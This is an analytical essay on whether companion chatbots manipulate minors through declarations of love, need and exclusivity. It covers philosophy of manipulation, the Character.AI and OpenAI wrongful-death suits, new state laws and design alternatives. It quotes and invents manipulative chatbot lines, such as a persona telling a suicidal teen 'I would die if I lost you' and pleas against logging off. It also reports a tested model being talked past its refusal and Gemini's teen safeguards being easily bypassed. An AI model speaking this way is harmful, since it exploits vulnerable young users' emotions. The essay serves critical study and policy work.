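*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which usually works by exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions. In its clearest example, an Australian newspaper reported in 2017 on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when users as young as 14 felt "useless" or "a failure", moments that advertisers could exploit. Facebook denied that it targeted advertisements this way. If it had, a teenager would have seen an advertisement without knowing that their low mood had triggered it.

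On this account, open guilt trips aren't manipulative. Susser and colleagues compare them to friends who parade martinis in front of someone trying not to drink. That person knows what the friends are doing, so the decision to drink is still their own, even if it's a bad one. Kai's plea seems equally open. According to the Harvard Gazette, some adults in the farewell experiments felt angry, guilty or creeped out, so they had clearly noticed the pressure.

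But Maya may be wrong about why the app sends the message. Susser and colleagues also discuss graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which aren't manipulative because smokers can guess their purpose. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden. Maya takes Kai's plea as part of a love story. If the app sends it because earlier users answered similar messages, its purpose is hidden from her in much the same way.

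*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He hasn't deceived her, because she already knows what he wants, but his sulking gives his wishes more weight than they should have. Kai's bedtime plea likewise gives Kai's supposed loneliness more weight than Maya's sleep.

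In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them a reason to do so. A father who gets his daughter to cancel a trip to New York by repeatedly saying he will be sick with fear manipulates her, even if his aim is obvious.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. This definition puts the burden on victims to notice, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restricting manipulators. A companion company could then answer every complaint about its chatbot's pleas with a lesson for teenagers on how chatbots work.

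### Whether a chatbot can manipulate

Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden. They also think the attempt has to succeed, and its effect on someone's decisions can be very hard to establish. They therefore concentrate on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Because that test depends on what a reasonable person should expect, it could arguably cover a company that rewards its chatbot for keeping teenagers talking, whatever the company hoped would happen.

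Noggle's 1996 account is harder to apply, because it defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) stresses that the influence has to be intentional. An employee who wrote "beg the user to stay" into Kai's instructions would meet that condition. A language model may have no view about which emotions suit Maya, and if so, it couldn't manipulate her under Noggle's definition. Anne Barnhill's account is easier to apply, because it depends on whether the influence makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against their own interests.

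Dropping intention altogether makes the definition of manipulation too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a man called Daniel. Another person triggers his sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. That person has influenced Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

Klenk's account fits chatbots best because it requires an aim but not an intention to mislead. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls the key feature indifference, because "carelessness" made manipulators sound lazy, and asks what explains the choice of method. A system that selects replies by how likely the user is to answer has something close to an aim, and its choice doesn't depend on whether the user has a good reason to answer. If Kai's plea comes only from training on romantic novels, Kai has no such aim and is more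 like the person who unsettled Daniel. The same plea could therefore be manipulative when one chatbot sends it but not when another does.

### The argument

The case against expressions of love and need has five premises:

1. The chatbot tells the user that it loves or needs them.
2. Nothing warrants the statement.
3. The statement persists because it keeps users engaged.
4. It works through the user's emotions or inexperience, and gives them no good reason to do what it moves them to do.
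5. Influence of that kind is manipulative, and worse when aimed at minors.

If all five are true, the statement is manipulative. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Role-play and consent

On one view, premise 1 is false because a character is speaking and the chatbot isn't telling the user anything. A user who asked for a love story would then have little reason to complain about a declaration of love. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that people's encounters with AI are elaborate make-believe, in which they imagine that it has a life of its own. Some users also see it that way. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues quote a woman who compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance books.

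Consent can affect whether manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama, or tricking an opponent in a game, may not be wrong. But this consent covers only the game itself, so a poker player who accepts bluffs about cards hasn't agreed to be deceived about whether the last train has gone. Similarly, Kai is a character, but when Kai says "don't log off", only the real Maya can act on the request, and she will be tired in the morning if she stays up.

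Voinea and colleagues call companion chatbots "leaky" fiction. Chapters in a novel and loading screens in a video game interrupt the story, but a chat with a companion chatbot looks just like a chat with a friend and can go on all day. They attribute this to deliberate design, and think teenagers are among the users most likely to confuse the story with real life. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) similarly accepts that the comparison with fiction is useful but denies that it resolves the ethical concerns.

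The objection that such language is only role-play holds when one character declares love to another, but not when a line is about what the user does in real life. Consent to the role-play also means little unless the user can withdraw it. If Maya, a user, writes "I'm really going to bed now" and her chatbot companion, Kai, simply says goodnight, she still controls the story.

### Feelings, causes and reasons

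Kai's "I love you" is evidence of Kai's instructions, but hardly any evidence of what the model feels, if it feels anything. The model would probably have written something cruel if its instructions had described Kai as a bully. Nobody has proved that language models feel nothing, so perhaps Kai does love Maya and premise 2 is false. But that possibility isn't enough to warrant the statement, which needs evidence.

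Expressions of need are even harder to defend. The model isn't normally working on Maya's conversation between messages, so nothing is wondering whether she will come back. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) goes further and argues that it makes no sense to care about an AI's good for its own sake. People who take AI suffering seriously will disagree, but they should also object to a chatbot telling a teenager that it needs her. If a company had built a chatbot that suffered whenever a 15-year-old went to bed, the company should fix it rather than leave her to comfort it.

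Companies can't fully answer premise 3 by saying that nobody meant their chatbots to plead. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person who wants someone to do something can manipulate them by being reckless about how they bring it about. Voinea and colleagues hold AI companies morally responsible for harm that they could foresee and prevent, since they can monitor conversations and change a chatbot after release. The makers of five apps have had good reason to check their chatbots since De Freitas and colleagues published how often each app answered goodbyes manipulatively.

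The factual claim in premise 3 is less certain. Selecting replies for engagement can favour clingy ones, but no companion company has shown whether this is why its chatbot pleads, and pleading seems to put most adults off. The pleas might remain only because nobody has bothered to remove them. The company would then be negligent, but the charge of manipulation would be much weaker, unless the company learned that the pleas were keeping some users up at night and still left them in.

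Premise 4 can hold even if users know that they are talking to a machine, haven't been tricked and can leave, because people can know that something isn't real and still respond to it. Voinea and colleagues illustrate this with a horror film about deadly snakes. They also describe a woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend. She didn't believe he was real, but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real".

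In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who knows his AI girlfriend is a program but lets himself feel adored. Kaczmarek considers this self-deception a minor fault that benefits can outweigh. But if the makers designed the girlfriend's affection to sell him a premium subscription or extract sensitive data, Kaczmarek would not hesitate to call the chatbot deceptive. The man knows he is talking to a program in both cases, so this knowledge doesn't make the affection acceptable.

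Maya might have good reasons to stay, such as enjoying the conversation, but the plea doesn't mention any of them. "Do you want to finish the song we were writing?" would point to one. That question could keep her up just as late, but it would let her weigh the song against her sleep.

### Friends, novels and teenagers' freedom

If premise 5 applied to every appeal to emotion, much of ordinary life would be wrong, including friends saying "I'll miss you" and novelists earning money by making readers cry. The philosopher Sarah Buss even argues that romantic love often involves manipulation and may require it.

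An emotional message can also give someone a good reason to act. When Priya says that she will miss Maya over the summer, Maya learns that writing to Priya would make her happy. Kai's message sounds the same, but there is probably nobody for Maya to make happy. Premise 5 applies the same standard to people, since Priya would be manipulating Maya if she pretended to be heartbroken so that Maya would cancel a holiday. A novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger wants people to keep reading, but the next chapter usually resolves it, and a novel can't produce a new plea when the reader tries to stop.

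Youth alone doesn't explain why manipulating minors should be worse than manipulating adults. Klenk points out that parents often get young children to do things without showing them the reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. But a parent who turns putting on shoes into a game is acting for the child's good, while a company whose app keeps a 14-year-old awake profits from her inexperience. Susser and colleagues also find influence more worrying the more closely it targets someone's particular weaknesses. A company whose app sends the same pleas to everyone isn't targeting minors, but it has less excuse for sending them to a user it knows is 14.

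Teenagers could object that adults are interfering with something private. A 16-year-old has a claim to private daydreams, including romantic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Sarah Skwire made a related criticism of two economists who called various sales practices manipulative. Skwire suggests that they did so because they thought the customers' choices were too irrational to explain any other way. Experts who reason like this can end up overruling people's choices in the name of protecting their freedom to choose.

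This objection counts strongly against reading teenagers' chats or banning every romantic story, but only weakly against removing a chatbot's pleas and possessive remarks. Such language interferes with teenagers' own decisions about when to sleep and whom to see, and a developer can remove it without any parent reading the chats.

### Four cases

**A self-written romance.** A 16-year-old invents a lighthouse keeper and a shipwrecked sailor, plays the keeper and asks the chatbot to make the sailor hopelessly in love. The sailor's "I love you" isn't manipulative. It is addressed to a character, it is there because she asked for it, and she has a good reason to read on, which is that she likes the story. The sailor can even beg the keeper not to leave the island. If she plays herself, the declaration comes closer to her own life, but she is still largely its author. The answer changes if she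 writes that she has to go to dinner and the sailor begs *her* to stay. (Sexual role-play with minors is a separate problem, and a teenager's having written the scene doesn't make it acceptable.)

A boy tells a chatbot that he has apologized to his brother, and it replies, "I'm proud of you." The chatbot has no evident basis for claiming the feeling, but its reply draws his attention to the fact that he did something difficult. He has good reason to be pleased, and he doesn't have to do anything in return. Kaczmarek considers ordinary simulated warmth deceptive only in a weak sense that applies to all virtual assistants. The same words would be manipulative if the chatbot said them because he had skipped a party to keep talking to it.

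When a chatbot says "I'll miss you" at a goodbye, the position of the sentence matters most. "Night! I'll miss you. Good luck tomorrow" is an ordinary way to say goodbye. "But I'll miss you..." in reply to "I should sleep" makes sleeping seem unkind. Voinea and colleagues give a harsher example, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday", which makes a day without writing seem like something to apologize for.

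Susser and colleagues describe how Uber's app showed drivers who tried to log off a message saying that demand was high and they could make more money. That message at least gave drivers a possible reason to stay, whereas "I'll miss you" only makes Maya feel guilty for leaving. A company could measure whether users take longer to leave when the chatbot says this. If they do, and the company keeps the line for that reason, the line is manipulative by Klenk's definition. It would be simpler to leave the line out for minors, since "Good luck tomorrow" is kind enough.

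**"Your parents don't understand you like I do"** is the clearest case of manipulative language. Noggle points out that Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, manipulates Othello largely by insinuation, until Othello treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence that his wife is unfaithful. A girl who often hears that her parents don't understand her may begin to take her mother's ordinary questions as further evidence that they don't. She may not notice the influence, because it sounds like sympathy. The chatbot also can't give her a good reason to believe the claim, since its only information about her parents is what she has typed.

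Some parents don't understand their children. If a gay boy's parents have told him that being gay is just a phase, a chatbot can fairly say that they don't seem to have understood him, and ask who else might. If it says that they don't understand him "like I do", the extra words don't help him and direct him back to the app.

### Where love, need and exclusivity come apart

The main fault of a chatbot's expression of love is that it is unwarranted. The chatbot isn't asking for anything, so a user who doesn't believe the words can ignore them, and a user who wants them in a story can consent to them. But they can also make later messages more effective. Kai's pleas would probably mean little to Maya if Kai hadn't spent weeks telling her that it loved her, so a declaration of love is less innocent when the chatbot also pleads.

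When a chatbot says it needs the user, it adds pressure. Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient can still refuse, but it is awkward. Noggle has since argued that such pressure works when people act against their own better judgement, as Maya does when she stays to comfort Kai though she knows she should sleep. The pressure is at least easy to see, and Maya can learn to ignore it.

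Expressions of exclusivity also affect people who never agreed to take part. Maya can consent to Kai's declarations, and even to its pleas within a story, but she can't consent on behalf of her mother or Priya when Kai belittles them. Such remarks can also make her easier to manipulate later, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as a feature of gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). If Maya comes to believe that only Kai understands her, she will have nobody else to ask whether its pleas are fair. Expressions of exclusivity are therefore morally worse than those of love or need, even when they sound kinder than a plea.

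## Lawsuits and laws about what chatbots say to minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had died by suicide in Florida that February. It was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, an account by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family. The suit also named Google, which had helped to finance and develop the technology, and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas).

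### What the chatbot told Sewell Setzer

Sewell spent months talking to characters on the app, mainly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that his companion took part in sexual role-play and presented itself as his romantic partner, and even as a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

The messages that have become public express love, exclusivity and need. The character told Sewell that it loved him. It urged him to stay "loyal" and not to engage with "other women". In an exchange The New York Times published in 2024, he mentioned thoughts of suicide. The character told him not to talk like that and added, "I would die if I lost you."

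On Sewell's last night, the character asked him to come home to it. He asked what it would say if he could come home right then, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." He died soon afterwards. His question would have alarmed anyone who had read the earlier messages. But a language model continuing a love story could write the same reply to a soldier returning from war, and nothing in the app seems to have checked whether Sewell's question was part of a story or a sign that he was in danger.

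Garcia testified that the chatbot never told Sewell that it wasn't human or that he should talk to someone who could help. Tech Justice Law goes further, saying the chatbot repeatedly steered him back to the subject of suicide. The exchange in the Times shows that the character tried at least once to dissuade him, but it did so by expressing need, which made a boy in distress responsible for keeping the chatbot alive.

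Character.AI expressed condolences and said it had added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line. It closed open-ended chat to minors a year later. It asked the judge to dismiss the case and claimed that Sewell's final messages were trade secrets, so Garcia was not allowed to read them, though her lawyers had.

### Turning a love story into a legal claim

No law in force at the time prohibited a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old that it loved him. The lawsuit therefore relied on older rules, mostly ones about dangerous products:

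- **Strict product liability.** A maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The family argued that the app's design was defective and that the company failed to warn of the dangers.
- **Negligence.** The company failed to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it could foresee.
- **Deceptive trade practices.** The company misled consumers. This theory fits a chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist better than one that says "I love you".

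The family also claimed wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the messages because users have a right to receive them.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including claims that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left Character.AI free to raise the argument again with more evidence. Tech Justice Law describes the ruling more strongly, reporting that she concluded chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

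She also accepted that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. Affectionate messages are hard to classify this way. A missing age check or crisis response is plainly a matter of design, and so is a reward model that favours clingy replies. A declaration of love from a persona written by another user looks more like expression. If the case had gone to trial, the family would have had to show that "come home to me" was a matter of design.

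Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed sums, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech, and that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026), Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The buyer plans to keep the platform running without the accounts of under-18s.

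### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript shows who brought up romance first, how often the chatbot said it loved the user, what it wrote each time the user mentioned suicide, and whether it ever offered a helpline. This may be most of the evidence a court needs for a claim that the company failed to respond to a child in danger.

The transcript can't show what would have happened without those messages. Tech Justice Law says that Sewell's mental health began to suffer shortly after he downloaded the app, and that he lost sleep, had problems at school and became isolated. The order of events fits the family's account, but it would also fit a boy who was becoming unhappy for other reasons and turned to the app more as he got worse, the pattern Huang and colleagues found in Chinese pupils. Both could be true. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and even if the app was one cause,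 the transcript wouldn't be enough to tell whether the declarations of love or the lost sleep harmed him.

Civil courts require less certainty than scientists do. A jury has to find it more likely than not that the company's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm, and it can read the messages alongside medical records, school reports and testimony from people who knew the child. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not liable, so a family usually also has to show that the suicide was foreseeable. Transcripts are strong evidence of this, because a company that holds hundreds of messages about suicide would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

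Lawyers select the chat excerpts that reach the public, quoting the worst messages when they represent a family and the helpful ones when they represent a company.

The two sides in *Raine v. OpenAI* selected very different parts of the same conversations, and both accounts can be accurate. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

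That message to Adam clearly expresses exclusivity, and it came from a general assistant with no romantic persona. But *Raine* is weak evidence about the effects of affectionate language, because the parents also allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death. The case matters here mainly because rules limited to dedicated companion apps would not have covered ChatGPT. States are now taking action against general assistants too. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

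### Washington's list

A statute can prohibit a kind of message in advance, while someone who sues does so after the harm and has to prove what caused it. Washington's HB 2225 is the most detailed attempt so far to prohibit emotional manipulation by chatbots.

It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that definitions like this may include general assistants and tutors. The special rules for minors apply if the operator knows that the user is under 18 or directs the chatbot to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The Washington State Legislature gave eight examples:

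| What the law lists | Closest kind of expression | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Need or love | "I miss you. Come and talk to me?" |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | Love, loosely | "You're the most amazing person I've ever talked to." |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | Love | "I'm so lucky to be your boyfriend." |
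| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | Need | "Don't go. I'll be all alone." |
| Output designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Exclusivity | "You don't need Priya. You've got me." |
| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | Exclusivity | "Let's not tell your mum about us." |
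| Statements designed to discourage breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | Need | "A whole week off? We have to talk every day." |
| Asking for gifts, purchases or other spending as necessary to keep the relationship | Need | "If you don't subscribe, I'll lose you." |

The list covers love most narrowly. It covers a chatbot that plays Maya's boyfriend, but may not cover one that plays her best friend and tells her "I love you" every night, unless a court counts the words as excessive praise. The eight items are examples of a broader category, so a prosecutor could still argue that a platonic "I love you" prolongs an emotional relationship. The law arguably permits some fiction, such as a story in which a sailor loves a lighthouse keeper, because the story creates no relationship with the *user*. But it has no explicit exception for role-play or for a user who asked for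 a romance.

Four items cover expressions of need, and the one on goodbyes is the easiest to enforce because it depends on what the chatbot wrote and what prompted it, not on what the company intended. An investigator could send a few hundred scripted farewells from a test account registered to a 14-year-old and count the replies that fall under the item, much as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit. This item would cover Kai's "It gets so quiet when you go", but not a request for reassurance in the middle of a conversation.

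The curiosity hook from the experiment with Jessie could fall under the item on discouraging breaks, but only if the state shows that the company designed it for that purpose. Internal test results would be good evidence, because a company that had compared two farewells and kept the one that delayed users would struggle to argue that the delay was unintended.

The two items on exclusivity cover most of what was worrying in Kai's replies about Priya. They probably don't cover "You're the only one who really understands me", which flatters Maya without telling her to avoid anyone.

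Because the law requires "reasonable measures", one stray plea among millions of messages isn't automatically a breach. The operator must also tell minors that the chatbot is artificial, at the start and at least every hour, and must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. However, that Act compensates individuals only for injury to their business or property, so a parent may have a claim for the money spent on a subscription, but a girl may have none for months of lost sleep.

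### Other states, China and Congress

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Love | Need | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Romantic bonds | Prompts to return, distress at leaving, spending | Isolation and secrecy |
| Oregon SB 1546 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Simulated romantic interest | Simulated dependence, guilt at leaving | Not listed |
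| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| New York S9051B | In force from 1 January 2027 | Claims of a relationship or emotions | Emotional appeals | Secrecy |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Emotional dependency in general | Emotional dependency in general | Emotional dependency in general |

**Oregon** Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers fewer products. It applies only to chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue, all as part of a simulated relationship. An assistant that only answers what it is asked might not be covered. For minors, the law targets statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human, "including" statements that simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence. Maya knows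 that Kai is a machine, so a company could argue that Kai's "I love you" misleads nobody and is therefore allowed. The wording also supports the opposite reading, that every simulated romance counts, which seems closer to what the legislature wanted.

Oregon's rule on goodbyes bars unsolicited messages of distress, loneliness or abandonment, and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a user wants to leave. Because the rule covers only "unsolicited" messages, it may allow a tragic parting scene that a teenager asks for. Oregon also makes private lawsuits easier than Washington does. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

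**California** passed SB 243, the earliest of the three laws that Gluck compares. It mainly requires disclosure. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. Kai could plead with Maya all evening without violating SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could ask about pleas and jealousy, which SB 243 doesn't mention.

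**New York** has gone furthest. A 2025 law already required reminders and referrals to crisis services (Pluribus News, *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*). A new law, signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include output that states or implies a relationship with the user, output framed as the AI's personal opinions or as emotional appeals, and flattery. Levy also lists messages that encourage secrecy.

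This would affect much milder language than anything on Washington's list. "I'm always here to listen", from the relational chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study, arguably implies a relationship, and "I'm proud of you" might too. Only the attorney general can pursue such cases, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The definition covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, but exempts tools such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else.

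MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. Arizona's governor vetoed such a bill.

China regulates the service as a whole. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reported on 10 April that the country's interim measures on "human-like interaction services" apply to systems that simulate personality in continuous emotional interactions. Providers may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* says the measures also impose specific duties concerning emotional dependency and addiction. A company can reword a message to get around a list of banned phrases more easily than to get around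 a rule against causing dependency, but it is also harder to tell in advance whether a message breaks the dependency rule.

The US Congress has not passed an equivalent. The House approved a package of online safety bills for children in June 2026, and a Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Separate Senate bills include the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, and a July proposal from Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would prohibit romantic interactions with children. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate it either, and a federal law could override state laws.

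### The critics' case

**Vague terms** are the most common complaint. Gluck told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of the bill, that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools that minors use every day. A company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation might make its chatbot curt with every teenager, or block teenagers from using it.

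Supporters can reply that regulators often fill in such details later, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* includes a section on rulemaking. But the complaint about vagueness is much stronger against some provisions than others. "Flattery" could include telling a girl that her poem is good, while simulated loneliness in reply to "goodnight" is specific enough that a developer should have no trouble recognizing it.

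Laws that require age checks make adults prove their age too and lead companies to collect sensitive data, but without checks a 13-year-old can type in a false birthday. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification is an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Washington's rule gives a company that doesn't market to children a reason to avoid finding out how old its users are. Oregon reduces that incentive by including operators that have "reason to believe" a user is a minor.

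New York requires age checks but tries to limit the privacy risk. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer at least one method that doesn't need a government identity document and must delete the age data afterwards. It would be simpler to apply some provisions to everyone. Adults in the farewell experiments disliked being pleaded with, so few would miss the pleas, and a company could remove them for all users without knowing anyone's age. That wouldn't work for romance, which many adults want.

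**Free speech** is the objection most likely to reach the Supreme Court. American courts are usually very strict with laws that restrict speech because of its content, and the chatbot laws restrict what a chatbot may express. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only correlation, not causation. A chatbot company could make the same argument about the evidence on affectionate language. No trial has tested how companion chatbots' declarations of love, need or exclusivity affect minors, and in the British trial of adults, a chatbot's warmth had no effect on emotional health.

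States have two main replies to First Amendment challenges. They can argue that chatbot output isn't speech at all, a question Judge Conway left open. Relying on this is risky, because the people who design a chatbot's manner and the people who want to read its output may have speech rights of their own. States can also argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. An app that tells a customer it will be lost without her subscription makes a false statement about a product in order to sell it. A chatbot's plea to keep talking at bedtime comes fairly close to that, at least when the company keeps the plea because it holds users' attention, but a love story that a 16-year-old asked for does not.

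Washington's provisions on spending and simulated distress therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than its ban on romantic bonds or New York's ban on opinions. The Washington law, HB 2225, also has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the ban on romantic bonds and still leave the company liable for its chatbot's simulated distress.

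## Design choices that reduce the manipulation

Laws like Washington's require a company to keep its chatbot from sending minors certain messages, but the company still has to decide what the chatbot will say instead. If the reply is so stiff that a lonely 15-year-old feels rebuffed, she may find an app with fewer rules.

### Four messages and how to answer them

All the replies in this table are invented.

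| The user writes | Manipulative | Cold | Kind and truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you love me?" | "More than anyone ever will. Don't you love me?" | "I am a language model. I do not have feelings." | "I'm an AI, so I can't honestly tell you that I do. It makes sense to want to hear it after the week you've had." |
| "Goodbye, I'm off to bed." | "Already? It's so lonely here without you." | "Session ended." | "Night! Good luck with the test." |
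| "You're the only one who gets me." | "I know. The others never will." | "You should speak to a counsellor." | "It's a relief when somebody follows what you mean. I only know what you type, though. Has anyone else come close, even once?" |
| "My parents don't care." | "They don't deserve you. I care." | "I can't comment on family matters." | "That's a lonely way to feel. What happened? If you ever feel unsafe at home, tell me and we'll work out who could help." |

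Manipulative replies ask for love in return, make going to bed seem unkind or criticise the people in the user's life. Cold replies avoid this but ignore why the user wrote. A girl whose friends have dropped her may ask "Do you love me?" partly to find out whether anyone could love her. A kind reply doesn't claim to love her, but responds to what happened with her friends. "Speak to a counsellor" is good advice for someone in danger, but it sounds dismissive in answer to a compliment.

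The chatbot's kind goodbye contains no question, because a question would give the girl a reason to stay. Its reply about her parents doesn't take sides, but it allows that she may be unsafe at home.

A chatbot also has to stay truthful when the user asks again. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of 18 chatbots by having a language model play teenagers. In one conversation, a simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked whether it cared. It answered that it was code without feelings, which the teenager found "kind of worse". It then refused to say "I love you", agreed to say it as pretence, and after the tenth message wrote it without any qualification. It repeated the words twice before explaining that it couldn't mean them. A steady, gentle refusal would have been kinder than saying the words and then taking them back.

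### What the large companies have promised

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT should put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. It should also take extra care with romantic role-play and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the rules forbid first-person romantic role-play with minors even in fiction.

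Google's rules come closest to naming the kind of language this report covers. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) says Google has protections to stop its Gemini chatbot from acting like a companion to minors or claiming human attributes. Gemini should also avoid language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs", which covers love and need but doesn't mention exclusivity.

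Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude and has been working on a way to detect them, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*. The constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that minors may reach the model anyway, for instance through other companies' apps. Its guidance on attachment applies to users of any age. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and shouldn't encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude can give people emotional support while helping them find support elsewhere.

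In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Under pressure, Meta removed those passages, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers would still be able to use its general assistant.

These documents describe what the companies intend. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports that users could easily talk the teenage version of Gemini out of its safeguards, and that it gave 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same adult-level replies. JCOTS is sceptical of voluntary promises because social media companies' promises did little to prevent harm. Google's promise about expressing needs is at least easy to check with a farewell audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues.

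### Romance, goodbyes and closeness

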